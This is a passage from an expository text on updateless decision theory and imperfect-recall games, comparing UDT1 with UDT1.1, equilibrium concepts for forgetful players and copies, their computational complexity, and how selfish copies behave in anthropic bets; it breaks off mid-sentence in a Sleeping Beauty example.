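Dai's original theory is now known as UDT1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives it a short formal definition. Dai's "mathematical intuition" becomes a function *M*, which gives the probability *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) that events will take the course *E* if the agent returns output *Y* on input *X*. When it receives *X*, it values each output at

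Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

and returns the one with the highest value. What the agent would do on some other input enters the calculation only through the predictions of *M*.

If the copy who sees the number 1 thinks that the other copy will choose whatever she chooses, A and B both lead to a match and she expects $0 from either. If she thinks that the other copy will do the opposite, A and B are both worth $10. The options tie in both cases, so she has to use some fixed rule, such as taking the option that comes first in the alphabet, and she chooses A. The copy who sees 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they match and get nothing.

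Less definite beliefs don't help her choose. If she thinks her copy will match her with probability *r* whichever option she picks, each option is worth 10(1 − *r*) dollars, so A and B tie for every value of *r*.

Dai had not expected this. In a comment on *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, an essay on the theory's history, he explains that he had assumed an agent that found the best output for each input would also find the best overall strategy, because the theory accounted for the links between the agent's instances.

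### Choosing a whole mapping

Under Dai's repair, UDT1.1, the agent first lists every mapping from inputs to outputs that it might follow (there are four in Dai's game). It works out what would happen if all its copies followed each one, and picks the best. It looks at its input only after choosing, and then returns the output that the mapping gives.

| On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
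|---|---|---|
| **A** | A | $0 |
| **B** | B | $0 |
| **A** | B | $10 |
| **B** | A | $10 |

Suppose the agent keeps the third mapping. The copy who sees 1 returns A, and the copy who sees 2 makes the same calculation, keeps the same mapping and returns B.

In McAllister's notation, the intuition now takes a mapping *f* in place of an input and an output, and the agent maximises

Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).

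The sum doesn't depend on the input, so an agent who remembers the winning mapping never has to repeat the calculation. Soares and Fallenstein call this way of deciding "policy selection".

*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* compares the agent's possible situations to players on a team. A UDT1 agent considers changing only its own move, as if its teammates decided independently, while UDT1.1 picks the moves for the whole team. The essay's practical example is an AI system building something with clones of itself underwater, where radio works badly. Each clone can work out the best plan for all of them and do its own part without swimming back to a meeting place.

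UDT1.1 requires more computation than UDT1. In Dai's game, UDT1 compares two acts and UDT1.1 compares four mappings, but the difference grows quickly in longer problems. An agent who acts ten times, and sees one of two signals after each act, has to plan for 1,023 different histories. With two acts available in each, it has about 10³⁰⁸ mappings to compare. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* argues that no method can do much better without assumptions about the environment, because for any mapping there is a conceivable environment that rewards that mapping and punishes every other. Dai's game is small enough to compare every mapping, but UDT1.1 is seldom a practical way to find the best choice, even though it defines what that choice is.

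### Whether a better intuition would be enough

McAllister replied to Dai that UDT1 can win the game without modification if it has a suitable mathematical intuition. If the copy who sees 1 is certain that, whatever she does, the other will choose B, she expects $10 from A and nothing from B, so she chooses A. If the copy who sees 2 is likewise certain that the other will choose A, she chooses B. Both predictions are then correct, and both copies collect the money. UDT1 allows this because Dai never specified how the intuition works.

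This reply rejects the symmetry in Dai's argument, where each copy's beliefs mirror the other's. Another reader also rejected it, arguing that seeing 1 and seeing 2 are different situations.

Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, called McAllister's reply cheating. McAllister had started from the right answer and given the agent beliefs that led to it. Nesov wrote that one could use the same method to "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice in any problem.

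McAllister then looked for conditions on the intuition that don't mention the right answer, and proposed three:

- The intuition is certain what will follow from each output.
- Its prediction for the output that the copy really gives is correct.
- If somebody interfered with one copy and changed her output, but left the other copy alone, the intuition's prediction for the changed output would be correct as well.

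There are sixteen ways to be certain in Dai's game. McAllister checked each one and found that only two, both of which win the game, meet all three conditions.

The third condition makes each copy treat the other's answer as fixed, so the only pairs of answers that satisfy it are Nash equilibria. This does no harm in Dai's game, because both equilibria without randomisation earn the full $10. It can cause a problem in a variant suggested by Vladimir Slepnev, who posted the donation game under the name cousin_it. In this variant, the copies get $12 each if copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B, and $10 each if they answer the other way round. Copies who both expect the $10 arrangement meet all of McAllister's conditions, and neither has a reason to change her answer. An agent using UDT1.1 compares the two mappings directly and chooses the one that pays $12.

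McAllister also accepted that two intuitions satisfy his conditions, so the agent's builder needs a further criterion, such as alphabetical order, to choose between them. He was not optimistic that the conditions would be enough in other games. Nesov objected that the builder has no such choice to make, because the intuition is supposed to be a general procedure that works out consequences from the problem it is given. He could not see how it would become certain of either arrangement here, but he thought it might learn enough to slightly favor one, and that this might be sufficient.

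A slight lean toward one mapping is enough if both copies share it. Suppose each thinks the copy with 1 has a 51 percent chance of choosing A, and the copy with 2 has the same chance of choosing B. The first copy values A at $5.10 and B at $4.90, and the second values B at $5.10 and A at $4.90, so they choose differently and win. But if each copy thinks the other is slightly more likely to choose B, both choose A and lose. McAllister's reply therefore depends on the copies' beliefs already favouring the same mapping, and UDT1 has no step that would bring this about.

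### Breaking the tie

UDT1.1 also needs the copies to break ties in the same way, because two of its mappings are equally good. If the copy who sees 1 followed "A on 1, B on 2" and the copy who sees 2 followed "B on 1, A on 2", both would choose A. Dai's copies avoid this because they run the same program, which lists the mappings in the same order and breaks the tie the same way for both.

Two agents whose programs are only similar can't rely on this. McAllister asked what would happen if the experimenter labelled them ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Programs that store the symbols differently might sort them differently. One reader proposed alphabetical order, which puts clubs first. Another thought that people usually start with spades, as in bridge, and somebody did a web search to check, which found 4,090 results for "spades, hearts, diamonds, clubs" and 2,950 for the reverse order. If each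 agent took its order from one of those results at random, they would agree only about 51 percent of the time.

Agents whose tie-breaks agree with probability *t* win with probability *t*, so relying on the tie-break beats tossing a coin whenever *t* is above 1/2. Tie-breaks are far more likely to agree for numbers and letters than for card suits, since most people who know both numbers and letters would pair 1 with A. Agents who can talk, or read each other's programs, can make certain that they agree. The $12 variant needs no tie-break, because it has only one best mapping, which agents with quite different programs could each find.

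Slepnev suggested that the players might not need identical code. If they all want the same outcome, nobody gains by cheating, so each can follow the simplest of the best plans and expect other rational players to do the same. A reader replied that this justifies an assumption about the other players but doesn't make it unnecessary. If the others have settled on a different plan, following the best one alone may do harm, as a lone "nay" does when all the other deciders say "yea". Choosing the simplest plan is also a tie-breaking rule, and two programs written in different languages may rank the plans' simplicity differently.

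### Copies without labels

Suppose the experimenter shows both copies the same blank card. The only fixed plans left are "always A" and "always B", and both lose. A coin that both copies can see doesn't help, because they would respond to it in the same way. They need private randomisation. If each chooses A with probability *p*, they differ with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it is also 1/2. Each copy then expects $5, half of what the labels were worth.

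Larger groups do much worse. Let *n* copies choose among *n* options and win only if they all choose differently. If each picks at random, there are *n*ⁿ equally likely combinations, and in *n*! of them no two copies coincide, so the probability of success is

*n*!/*n*ⁿ.

| Copies and options | Probability that all differ |
|---|---|
| **2** | 0.5 |
| **3** | 0.22 |
| **4** | 0.094 |
| **5** | 0.038 |
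| **10** | 0.00036 |

Favouring some options over others lowers the chance of success, which is *n*! times the product of the probabilities given to the options. That product is largest when the probabilities are all equal. With equal probabilities, adding one copy and one option to a large group cuts the chance to about 37 percent of what it was.

Ten labelled copies with a shared program always succeed, but the labels don't help without the shared tie-break, because 3,628,800 mappings give ten copies ten different options. If each copy independently picked one of these mappings at random, her own option would be equally likely to be any of the ten, and the chance that all ten differ would again be 0.00036.

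The taxi game of Emmons and colleagues becomes a milder version of the two-copy game if each group needs only one taxi. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go to the same group. Having each taxi toss a fair coin is now the best common strategy instead of the worst, with an average payoff of 1.5.

Sometimes copies do better by not trying to differ. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They earn 1 if they all choose *a*, slightly more (1 + ε) if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If the robots can't tell themselves apart, their best way to try for the larger prize is for each to choose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, which succeeds about 39 percent of the time. They should therefore all choose *a* unless the larger prize exceeds 2.58.

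Any difference between the two agents, not just a number, can serve as a label if each agent can observe its own side of the difference and their shared plan covers both sides. Emmons and colleagues also consider taxis that receive a common plan before either knows where it will start. The plan can specify an action for each starting place, so taxis that start in different places can act differently while following the same plan. Dai's copies do the same when they share a mapping.

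### Slepnev's two button games

In an online discussion, Slepnev and another contributor disagreed about what UDT1.1 adds. Slepnev said that it makes more equilibria reachable, and that choosing among them is a separate matter. To show the difference, he described two games in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | none | the experimenter tells each which button to press, perhaps the same one, perhaps not |
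| **Payoffs** | both press 1: $100 each; both press 2: $200 each; different buttons: nothing | both obey: $500 each; only one obeys: $100 each; neither obeys: nothing |
| **Stable outcomes without randomising** | both press 1, or both press 2 | both obey |

The first game has two such equilibria, one better than the other, and Slepnev thought UDT1 could handle it. His UDT1 agent tries to prove statements of the form "if all my instances who see this do that, the payoff will be so much". Alice and Bob see the same thing, so each can prove that the payoff will be $200 if both press 2 and $100 if both press 1.

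The second game has a single equilibrium, but this agent can't find it. Suppose the experimenter tells Alice to press 1 and Bob to press 2. Alice can consider what happens if everyone who is told "1" obeys, but the payoff also depends on what Bob does when told "2", so she can't prove that obeying leads to $500. UDT1.1 can prove that the mapping "press whatever you are told" always earns $500. If the instructions are independent and each button is equally likely, "always press 1" averages $175, and "press the other button" earns nothing.

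Slepnev's opponent pointed out that the strategy with the highest common payoff is always a Nash equilibrium, so an agent who picks the best mapping can be seen as picking the best equilibrium. He also thought that UDT1 solves the first game only by assuming a link between Alice's choice and Bob's. If Alice treats Bob's choice as independent, she presses 2 only if she thinks the probability that he will press 2 is above 1/3. He could not see why the second game required UDT1.1, since obeying is better unless Alice thinks that her obeying makes Bob less likely to obey.

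He could have put this more strongly. If Bob obeys with probability *q* when Alice obeys and with probability *s* when she doesn't, then obeying is worth 100 + 400*q* dollars and disobeying is worth 100*s* dollars. Obeying is worth at least as much for any *q* and *s*, and the two options tie only if Bob is certain to do the opposite of what Alice does. Even an agent that relied on proofs would obey if it could compare a guaranteed minimum with a possible maximum, since obeying always earns at least $100 and disobeying never earns more than that.

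Slepnev replied that they had different versions of the theory in mind. He preferred one based on proofs because it makes clear what the theory can do. He agreed that a UDT1 agent who used a vaguer mathematical intuition might solve more problems, but said nobody could tell until somebody had made the intuition precise.

His second game therefore shows a limit of agents who act only when they can prove an exact payoff. Dai's game is a better example of what he meant, because A and B tie there however alike the copies are, so a UDT1 agent has no basis for choosing. But UDT1.1 also selects among equilibria, and in the $12 variant it rejects one that pays $10. Players in the first button game would also need a way to select among equilibria if the experimenter numbered the rooms. Alice would then see something that Bob doesn't, so her proof about everyone who sees what she sees would no longer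 cover him. If each player expected the other to press 1, they would settle for $100.

Dai proposed his repair only for agents with the same source code and preferences. Agents with different code may choose different mappings when several are tied for best, and agents with different preferences may disagree about which mappings are best. He suspected that links between decisions would never be enough to give such agents a fair outcome, since those links had not been enough for two copies who both wanted the same $10.

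## Two players, each made of several copies

Dai's two copies had no opponent, so being predictable did them no harm. If the copies face an opponent who gains whatever they lose, they have a reason to randomise so that he can't predict their actions. But if they randomise separately, they can't be sure of acting together.

Game theorists study this problem with games of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets something she once knew or did. An information set in such a game is a group of positions that a player can't tell apart when she has to move. The model fits copies because a copy that doesn't know what another copy saw is like a player who saw it and forgot. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* applies the model to programs that run in many places from the same source code.

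A player is absentminded if she can meet the same information set twice in one game, as the driver does at his two intersections. A player whose copies are in identical rooms is absentminded, but numbering the rooms would make her only forgetful. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) see no sharp distinction between an absentminded player, several copies of one agent, and interchangeable agents who all use the same strategy.

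The model also describes teams. Bridge partners win and lose together but can't show each other their cards, so if they count as one player, that player forgets North's hand whenever South moves. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a game between two such teams as equivalent to a game between two players with imperfect recall.

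### A penalty shoot-out with no Nash equilibrium

*Imperfect-Recall Games* adapts a small example from a game by Wichardt. A footballer chooses left or right before the whistle. Just before she kicks, she chooses again, having forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices agree. The goalkeeper dives left or right without knowing either choice. The footballer could equally be two copies of one agent, each making one of the choices, in rooms marked "first" and "second". The table gives her payoffs, and the goalkeeper loses whatever she gains.

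| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left both times** | −1 | 3 |
| **Right both times** | 3 | −1 |
| **One of each** | −1 | −1 |

Suppose she chooses left with probability *a* the first time and *b* the second time, and the goalkeeper dives left with probability *q*. Her expected payoff is

−1 + 4 × [*ab*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*q*].

Always choosing left is worth 3 − 4*q* and always choosing right is worth 4*q* − 1, so for any *q* the better one is worth at least 1. If she randomises at either choice, the choices sometimes differ, and she gets −1 when they do. Her best reply to any goalkeeper is therefore a fixed plan. But if she always shoots left, the goalkeeper does best to dive left, and then she would do better to shoot right. Likewise, if she always shoots right, the goalkeeper does best to dive right, and she would do better to shoot left.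 At least one of them therefore always has a reason to change.

The two players could not settle on tossing fair coins for every choice, because the footballer would do better by switching. She would get 0 on average if both tossed coins, since her choices would agree only half the time, but she could get 1 by always shooting left against a goalkeeper who tosses a coin.

The order in which the players reveal their strategies also matters. She can guarantee herself only 0 if she has to announce her probabilities first, but the goalkeeper can't hold her below 1 if he has to announce his first. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a Nash equilibrium exactly when these two values are equal.

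### A random signal that both selves share

The problem disappears if the footballer's two selves can see the same coin toss and the goalkeeper can't. Both selves choose left on heads and right on tails, so their choices always agree and the goalkeeper still can't predict them. The footballer gets 1 on average, and if the goalkeeper dives each way half the time, neither player can gain by changing strategy.

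The selves have to read the signal the same way. If they do this only 99 percent of the time, she gets 0.98, while a fixed plan against the same goalkeeper would still get her 1. There is again no exact Nash equilibrium, but neither player can gain more than 0.02 by deviating.

A mixed strategy is a random choice among complete fixed plans. With a behavioural strategy, the player randomises independently at each information set, as copies do with private randomisation. Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equally powerful for players with perfect recall. They differ for players with imperfect recall, who may not remember which plan they selected. *Imperfect-Recall Games* leaves out mixed strategies because they would give the player a form of memory.

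This objection is weaker for copies. A woman who expects to be copied can toss a coin beforehand, and both copies will remember the result. Copies who leave an incubator without shared memories would need someone to give them a signal.

A shared signal can also help players who have no opponent. In an example from *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, two players get 12 each if they both pick yellow, both pick blue or both pick green, 10 each if they both pick red, and nothing if their colours differ. If nothing distinguishes the three better colours, picking one of them at random gets each player only 4 on average, so both should pick red. With a shared signal that selects one of the three, they can both pick that colour and get 12 each.

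Copies running the same program could get the 12 without a signal by breaking ties in the same order, as Dai's copies did. This wouldn't help in the shoot-out, where a goalkeeper who knew the program could work out the order too.

### Equilibrium among the selves

Without a shared signal, one can weaken the requirement for an equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* compares three requirements, which differ in how much of her strategy a player may change when looking for an improvement.

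| Equilibrium | What a player may change | What she holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | Her whole strategy | The other players' strategies |
| **EDT** | What she does at one information set, every time she reaches it | Her choices elsewhere and the other players' strategies |
| **CDT** | What she does on one occasion | Her choices on all other occasions and the other players' strategies |

Every Nash equilibrium is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. The second relation follows from the reasoning about small changes that underlies Taylor's theorem. As in one-player games, EDT and CDT differ only if a player is absentminded.

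The footballer isn't absentminded, because she knows which of her two choices she is making. If all three choices are coin tosses, neither of her selves can gain by changing only its own choice, since each gets 0 from either direction. The tosses are therefore an equilibrium among her selves, though not a Nash equilibrium.

A much worse outcome passes the same test. If she always shoots left and the goalkeeper always dives left, she gets −1 every time. If only one of her selves switched to right, their choices would differ and she would still get −1. She would score only if both selves switched together. This outcome is therefore an equilibrium, even though she could guarantee herself 0 by tossing two coins.

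*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) uses a game that separates EDT from CDT. A policeman chasing the absentminded driver waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second. A camera at the second exit catches her if she leaves there. If she escapes, she gets 1 and he loses 1. She gets 0 if she is caught.

| | Policeman at the first exit | Policeman on the highway |
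|---|---|---|
| **Leave at the first exit** | 0 | 1 |
| **Leave at the second exit** | 0 | 0 |
| **Never leave** | 1 | 0 |

Suppose she continues with probability *p* at each exit and he waits at the first exit with probability *q*. Her expected payoff is

*p*²*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Randomising risks taking her to the camera, so her best reply is always either to leave at once or never to leave. As in the shoot-out, there is no Nash equilibrium. There is no EDT equilibrium either, because each player has only one information set, and changing a player's choice there changes that player's whole strategy.

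There is a CDT equilibrium. The policeman is indifferent between his two positions when *p*² = 1 − *p*, so *p* is about 0.62. At an exit, the driver uses SIA and expects to gain

(2*pq* + *q* − 1)/(1 + *p*)

by continuing. This is zero when *q* = 1/(1 + 2*p*), or about 0.45. Neither she at a single exit nor the policeman then has a reason to change.

Before setting out, she values this equilibrium at about 0.38. Against the same policeman, she would get 0.55 by always leaving at the first exit and 0.45 by never leaving. Her equilibrium strategy is her worst reply to him, but it is also the most cautious, since every other *p* guarantees her less if he learns what it is. If she could toss a coin in the bar to choose between the two fixed plans and remember the result, she could guarantee herself 0.5.

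### Why the selves always have an equilibrium

Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has at least one CDT equilibrium, however forgetful its players are. Their proof replaces each player with separate agents who act for her on different occasions.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* gives a more direct proof. The proof adjusts any given set of strategies by slightly raising the probability of each act that would do better than its player's current mixture. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. In that set, no act would do better than its player's current mixture, so the set is an equilibrium.

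Lambert and colleagues' proof assumes that players form their beliefs by SIA. They leave open whether an equilibrium always exists under other rules.

An EDT equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist, even in the shoot-out. Suppose the footballer can't tell her first choice from her second, and let her payoff for shooting left when the goalkeeper dives left be λ instead of −1. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that an EDT equilibrium exists only if λ is at least 3. Then always shooting left gets her at least 3 wherever he dives, so she no longer needs to surprise him.

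Lambert and colleagues also use their result to deal with empty threats. In a longer version of the chase, the driver can surrender at the start, which gives both players 0. If she flees, the policeman can ram her car before she reaches the highway, which gives each of them −1. In one Nash equilibrium, she surrenders because he would ram her. The usual refinements rule out threats nobody would carry out, but they leave this game with no equilibrium. If the players follow the equilibrium among selves on the highway, he expects to lose only 0.38 by letting her drive on, so he has no reason to ram her, and she flees.

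They think their approach suits an organisation whose members share a goal but can't coordinate. They trace this reading of imperfect recall to Isbell in 1957. They concede that the approach suits a player less well if she has more control over her later choices. In the shoot-out, for example, a footballer who could settle both choices together would never keep shooting at a goalkeeper who was already there.

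### Choosing a strategy before the game

In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022), the player chooses a complete strategy before play and commits to it. Her strategy must also be the best one for situations she doesn't expect to reach, but she may compare it only with strategies that her selves could carry out with the information they will have.

An example from Piccione and Rubinstein shows what this restriction rules out. A fair coin lands left or right. The player sees the result and can either stop for a payoff of 2 or continue. If she continues, she forgets the result and has to guess it.

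| | Stop | Continue and guess left | Continue and guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coin lands left** | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| **Coin lands right** | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Her best plan is to stop on left and to continue and guess right on right, for an average payoff of 3. When the coin lands left, she would rather continue and guess left, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. But her later self won't know about the change of plan and will guess right. The change would work only if she could send her later self a message, which the rules don't allow. Halpern and Pass therefore do not count it as an available deviation.

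They also point out that an agent can commit to a strategy only if she remembers which one she chose. Suppose that when the coin lands right, guessing left pays −6 and guessing right pays 3, so that the two sides are symmetrical. Continuing on one side and stopping on the other is then worth 2.5, whichever side she continues on, if her later self guesses correctly. But if her later self has to work out the plan again, she may break the tie the other way and get −6. If she breaks it the same way with probability *t*, continuing is worth 3*t* − 6(1 − *t*), which exceeds the 2 from stopping only when *t* is above 8/9. Agents whose programs are similar but not identical may therefore do better to stop.

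Halpern and Pass let a player choose her strategy at random before the game, and that strategy can itself involve randomising at each information set. An absentminded player does best with a single toss beforehand in the chase, but needs a fresh toss at each intersection in the original driver problem. Isbell found a game that has no Nash equilibrium if players use only one of these two kinds of randomisation. If players can combine them, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, including one that survives small mistakes.

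Copies who can share a hidden coin have good reason to prefer this arrangement to an equilibrium among selves. In the shoot-out they get 1 instead of 0 or −1, and in the chase the driver gets 0.5 instead of 0.38.

### How hard the equilibria are to find

Small games like these need only a little algebra, but the work can grow very quickly in larger ones. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also quickly solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast solution.

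*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that deciding whether one forgetful player can reach a given expected payoff is NP-hard. This holds even with a single information set and at most three moves in a row. It also holds without absentmindedness, in games with at most four moves and two options at each choice. A player with perfect recall, by contrast, can find her best plan quickly.

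Finding the best plan is hard because a forgetful player's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities she chooses, as with *p*² for the driver, and any polynomial can arise from some game of this kind. A method that worked for every game would therefore have to maximize every such polynomial.

The next table combines these results with the several-player results from *Imperfect-Recall Games*. "Moderate accuracy" means that the permitted error doesn't shrink too quickly as the game grows.

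| | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | Always exists, but NP-hard to find | May not exist, and deciding whether it does is probably harder than NP |
| **EDT** | Always exists; fast to moderate accuracy if the number of options per choice is limited | May not exist, and deciding whether it does is probably harder than NP |
| **CDT** | Always exists; fast to moderate accuracy | Always exists; as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game |

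Deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is harder because it requires finding strategies and then checking them against every possible deviation. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that the problem is this hard even when two players have opposite interests, neither is absentminded, and only moderate accuracy is required. The proof attaches the shoot-out to another game. The combined game has an equilibrium only if the players have reason to avoid the shoot-out, which depends on what one player can secure in the other game, and that is itself hard to determine. Removing chance events from the rules doesn't make any of these problems easier in general, because an absentminded player's own randomising can replace them.

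Carminati and colleagues study games between two opposing sides without absentmindedness. They find that coordination before play guarantees an equilibrium and also makes the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff somewhat easier to find. If the members of each side can share randomness, a fast method could find this strategy by repeatedly consulting a solver for NP problems. If they must randomise separately, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder.

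They also convert each forgetful player's problem into one with perfect recall, so that standard methods apply. The size of the new problem depends on how much the player can forget or, for a team, how differently informed its members are. With two options at each choice, their upper limit on the size triples each time their measure of this forgetting or difference rises by one. Their method is therefore fastest when team members know nearly the same things.

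In *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) keep private randomisation and solve a series of increasingly accurate approximations. Their method approaches a Nash equilibrium if there is one and otherwise proves that none exists. It finishes after finitely many steps for almost all games, but the problem is still hard in the worst case. In tests on single-player problems, Tewolde and colleagues found that a commercial solver could find the best plan only in tiny examples, while methods for finding CDT equilibria could handle much larger ones.

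Some games with forgetful players can be solved quickly. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a new class of these games, extending an earlier class in which players forget only their own past actions. It also shows how to convert any game without absentmindedness into one in the earlier class, though the converted game can be exponentially larger.

### Who counts as one player

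These results establish when an equilibrium must exist for copies with a common goal and an independent opponent, but not which agents should count as one player. That choice determines the answer in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Under all three definitions, mutual defection is the only equilibrium if the twins are two players who each want the most money for themselves, but they should cooperate if they are one player who wants the largest total.

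This is surprising for EDT, since an evidential reasoner who cares only about her own money still cooperates with her twin. But an EDT equilibrium links a player's choices only to her own choices at the same information set. It treats the other player's strategy as fixed, even if he is an exact copy who will reason as she does.

The same assumption affects the shoot-out. Suppose everybody is tossing coins, and the footballer considers always shooting left. She expects to get 1 because she assumes that the goalkeeper will keep tossing his coin. Now suppose his decision procedure resembles hers, so that with probability *r* he foresees her switch and dives left. The switch is then worth

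*r* × (−1) + (1 − *r*) × 1 = 1 − 2*r*,

and once *r* reaches 1/2 it is no better than the 0 she already gets. The coin tosses, which were not a Nash equilibrium, can then be stable after all.

The model also requires all of a player's copies to share one payoff. Copies who each want money for themselves must count as separate players, however similar their reasoning is.

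## Selfish copies, when one gains and another pays

In the green rooms bet, every copy cared as much about the others' money as about her own. Suppose each now cares only about her own. The terms stay the same. If all the copies in green rooms say yes, the experimenter pays each of them $1 and takes $3 from each copy in a red room.

Before anyone has seen her walls, each copy is as likely to be in a green room as in a red one. Under the protocol "say yes in a green room", she expects

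1/2 × $1 − 1/2 × $3 = −$1,

so all twenty would agree to refuse. But a copy who sees green walls will gain $1 if the bet goes ahead, whatever the digit of pi is. She also risks nothing by saying yes, because the bet is simply off if another copy refuses.

The next table compares what a unanimous yes is worth to the two kinds of copies.

| | Copies who care about all twenty | Selfish copies |
|---|---|---|
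| **Before seeing the walls** | −$20 | −$1 |
| **Green walls, 90% sure the digit is 1** | +$5.60 | +$1 |
| **Green walls, 50% sure the digit is 1** | −$20 | +$1 |
| **Red walls, 10% sure the digit is 1** | −$45.60 | −$3 |

When copies share a goal, their answer in a green room depends on how likely the digit is to be 1, which is why the choice between anthropic rules mattered. A selfish copy gains $1 whatever that probability is, so it doesn't affect her answer. Bostrom's division of responsibility doesn't make her refuse either, because her share is worth 0.9 × $1/18 + 0.1 × $1/2 = $0.10.

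Changing the numbers does little to remove the conflict when the copies are selfish. When they shared a goal, the conflict disappeared if ten of them woke in each colour, or if the loss in a red room was more than about $4.56. Selfish copies in green rooms accept however the copies are split between the colours and whatever the loss, even $1,000 for each red room, although beforehand they all want to refuse whenever the loss is larger than the gain.

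Nobody has made a mistake about probability. The −$1 is the average of the +$1 a copy gets in a green room and the −$3 she gets in a red one. When she sees green walls, she learns that she is one of the copies who gain, and from then on her interests differ from those of the copies in red rooms.

### Holding the winners to the plan

Before the experimenter copies her, the sleeper could change the payoffs by leaving money in escrow, on terms that make any copy who says yes forfeit $2. A copy in a green room would then lose $1 overall by accepting, so she would refuse, and the arrangement would cost nothing. Armstrong mentions escrow, public promises and rewriting one's own motives as ways to bind a later self.

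Yudkowsky claimed that an agent who cares about her own future, but not about other copies of herself, will tend to change her motives so that her future copies care about each other. By doing so she maximises the pleasant experience she can expect over all her future selves.

The comments on Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* contain an example that supports him. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. If the egoist thinks she is equally likely to become either copy, she expects half a unit from the selfish choice and a full unit from the generous one, so she wants the chooser to be generous. But if the chooser is still an egoist, she will take the 1 unit, so the original has a reason to become another kind of agent before the copying.

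In the green rooms, however, caring about the other copies isn't enough to prevent a loss. The copies in the original bet already care equally about all twenty, and they accept because they value a yes at +$5.60. A sleeper who only made her copies care this way would still lose an average of $1 per copy. She would also have to make them either follow the plan without updating or count only a share of each joint result. The escrow arrangement works even if the copies stay selfish.

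The change also has to come early. Dai describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anybody who hasn't made the same observation. In a green room, this agent no longer counts the losses in red rooms, so it values saying yes at 0.9 × $18 + 0.1 × $2 = +$16.40. If it could rewrite itself then, it would keep its current values rather than return to its earlier ones.

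Such an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, and so does one that cares only about its own perceptions. The rooms present a similar choice with smaller sums. A copy who refuses gives up $1 because the same rule would have saved her $3 if she had been in a red room. Dai's other design works like UDT, which does pay, and is created with a fixed description of the individual it cares about. Humans aren't born with such a description. Dai suggests that a human, unlike these agents, might decide that narrowing her concern was a mistake and return to her earlier values. If she returned to the values she held before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish.

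Yudkowsky's claim is therefore plausible for an agent who can change herself before the copying and doesn't favour any of her successors. An agent who expects to continue in one particular body, and doesn't care about the new ones, has no such reason to make them care about each other. If an incubator creates the copies, there is no earlier self to make the change.

### Paying each decider privately

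Paying people individually can change a group's best plan without creating any conflict. In a comment on Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), a reader called Manfred asked what would happen in the donation game if the deciders kept the money. On heads, the sole decider gets $100 for saying yea or $700 for saying nay. On tails, each of the nine deciders gets $1,000 if they all say yea or $700 if they all say nay. Non-deciders get nothing.

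Before the toss, the two plans are worth the following amounts to each of the ten people:

yea: 1/2 × 1/10 × $100 + 1/2 × 9/10 × $1,000 = $455,

nay: 1/2 × 1/10 × $700 + 1/2 × 9/10 × $700 = $350.

They should now pledge to say yea, although nay was the better plan for the charity. A person who learns that she is a decider agrees, since she values yea at $910 and nay at $700. Both values are twice the earlier figures, because she had a 1/2 chance of becoming a decider and would otherwise have got nothing.

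The answer changes because there are more payments. When all the deciders said yea and the coin landed tails, the charity received one donation of $1,000, but the deciders now receive $9,000 between them. A decider thinks tails is nine times as likely as heads, and tails now also brings nine times as many payments. If the experimenter made a separate donation for each decider, people who cared only about the charity should also say yea. If he instead divided a single payment among selfish deciders, each person would expect a tenth of what the charity used to get, so they should say nay.

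Manfred briefly thought the private version might solve the original puzzle, but he withdrew the idea because the players in the original game want to help a charity and don't care how much the other players gain. Armstrong pointed out that the figures of $455 and $350 also apply to players who want to maximize the average gain of all ten.

The rooms lead to a conflict and the private donation game doesn't because of what happens to people who have no say. A selfish person's ex ante value is

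P(she decides) × her value if she decides + P(she doesn't) × her value if she doesn't.

In the private donation game, the last value is zero under both plans, so learning that she is a decider can't change which plan she prefers. In the rooms game, that value is −$3 if the others say yes and zero if they refuse. A copy in a green room leaves out that loss, which was the only reason to refuse.

### The price of a coupon

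Armstrong uses a bet in the Sleeping Beauty problem to show how a copy's concern for other copies affects what she should do. Every time Beauty wakes, a machine offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The seller is a machine because a completely altruistic Beauty would also care about a human seller's profit. She can't tell her wakings apart, so she will make the same decision at each.

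Suppose Beauty gives all her money to a cause. If she pays £*x* per coupon, she gains 1 − *x* twice on tails and loses *x* once on heads. Before she falls asleep, the plan to buy is worth

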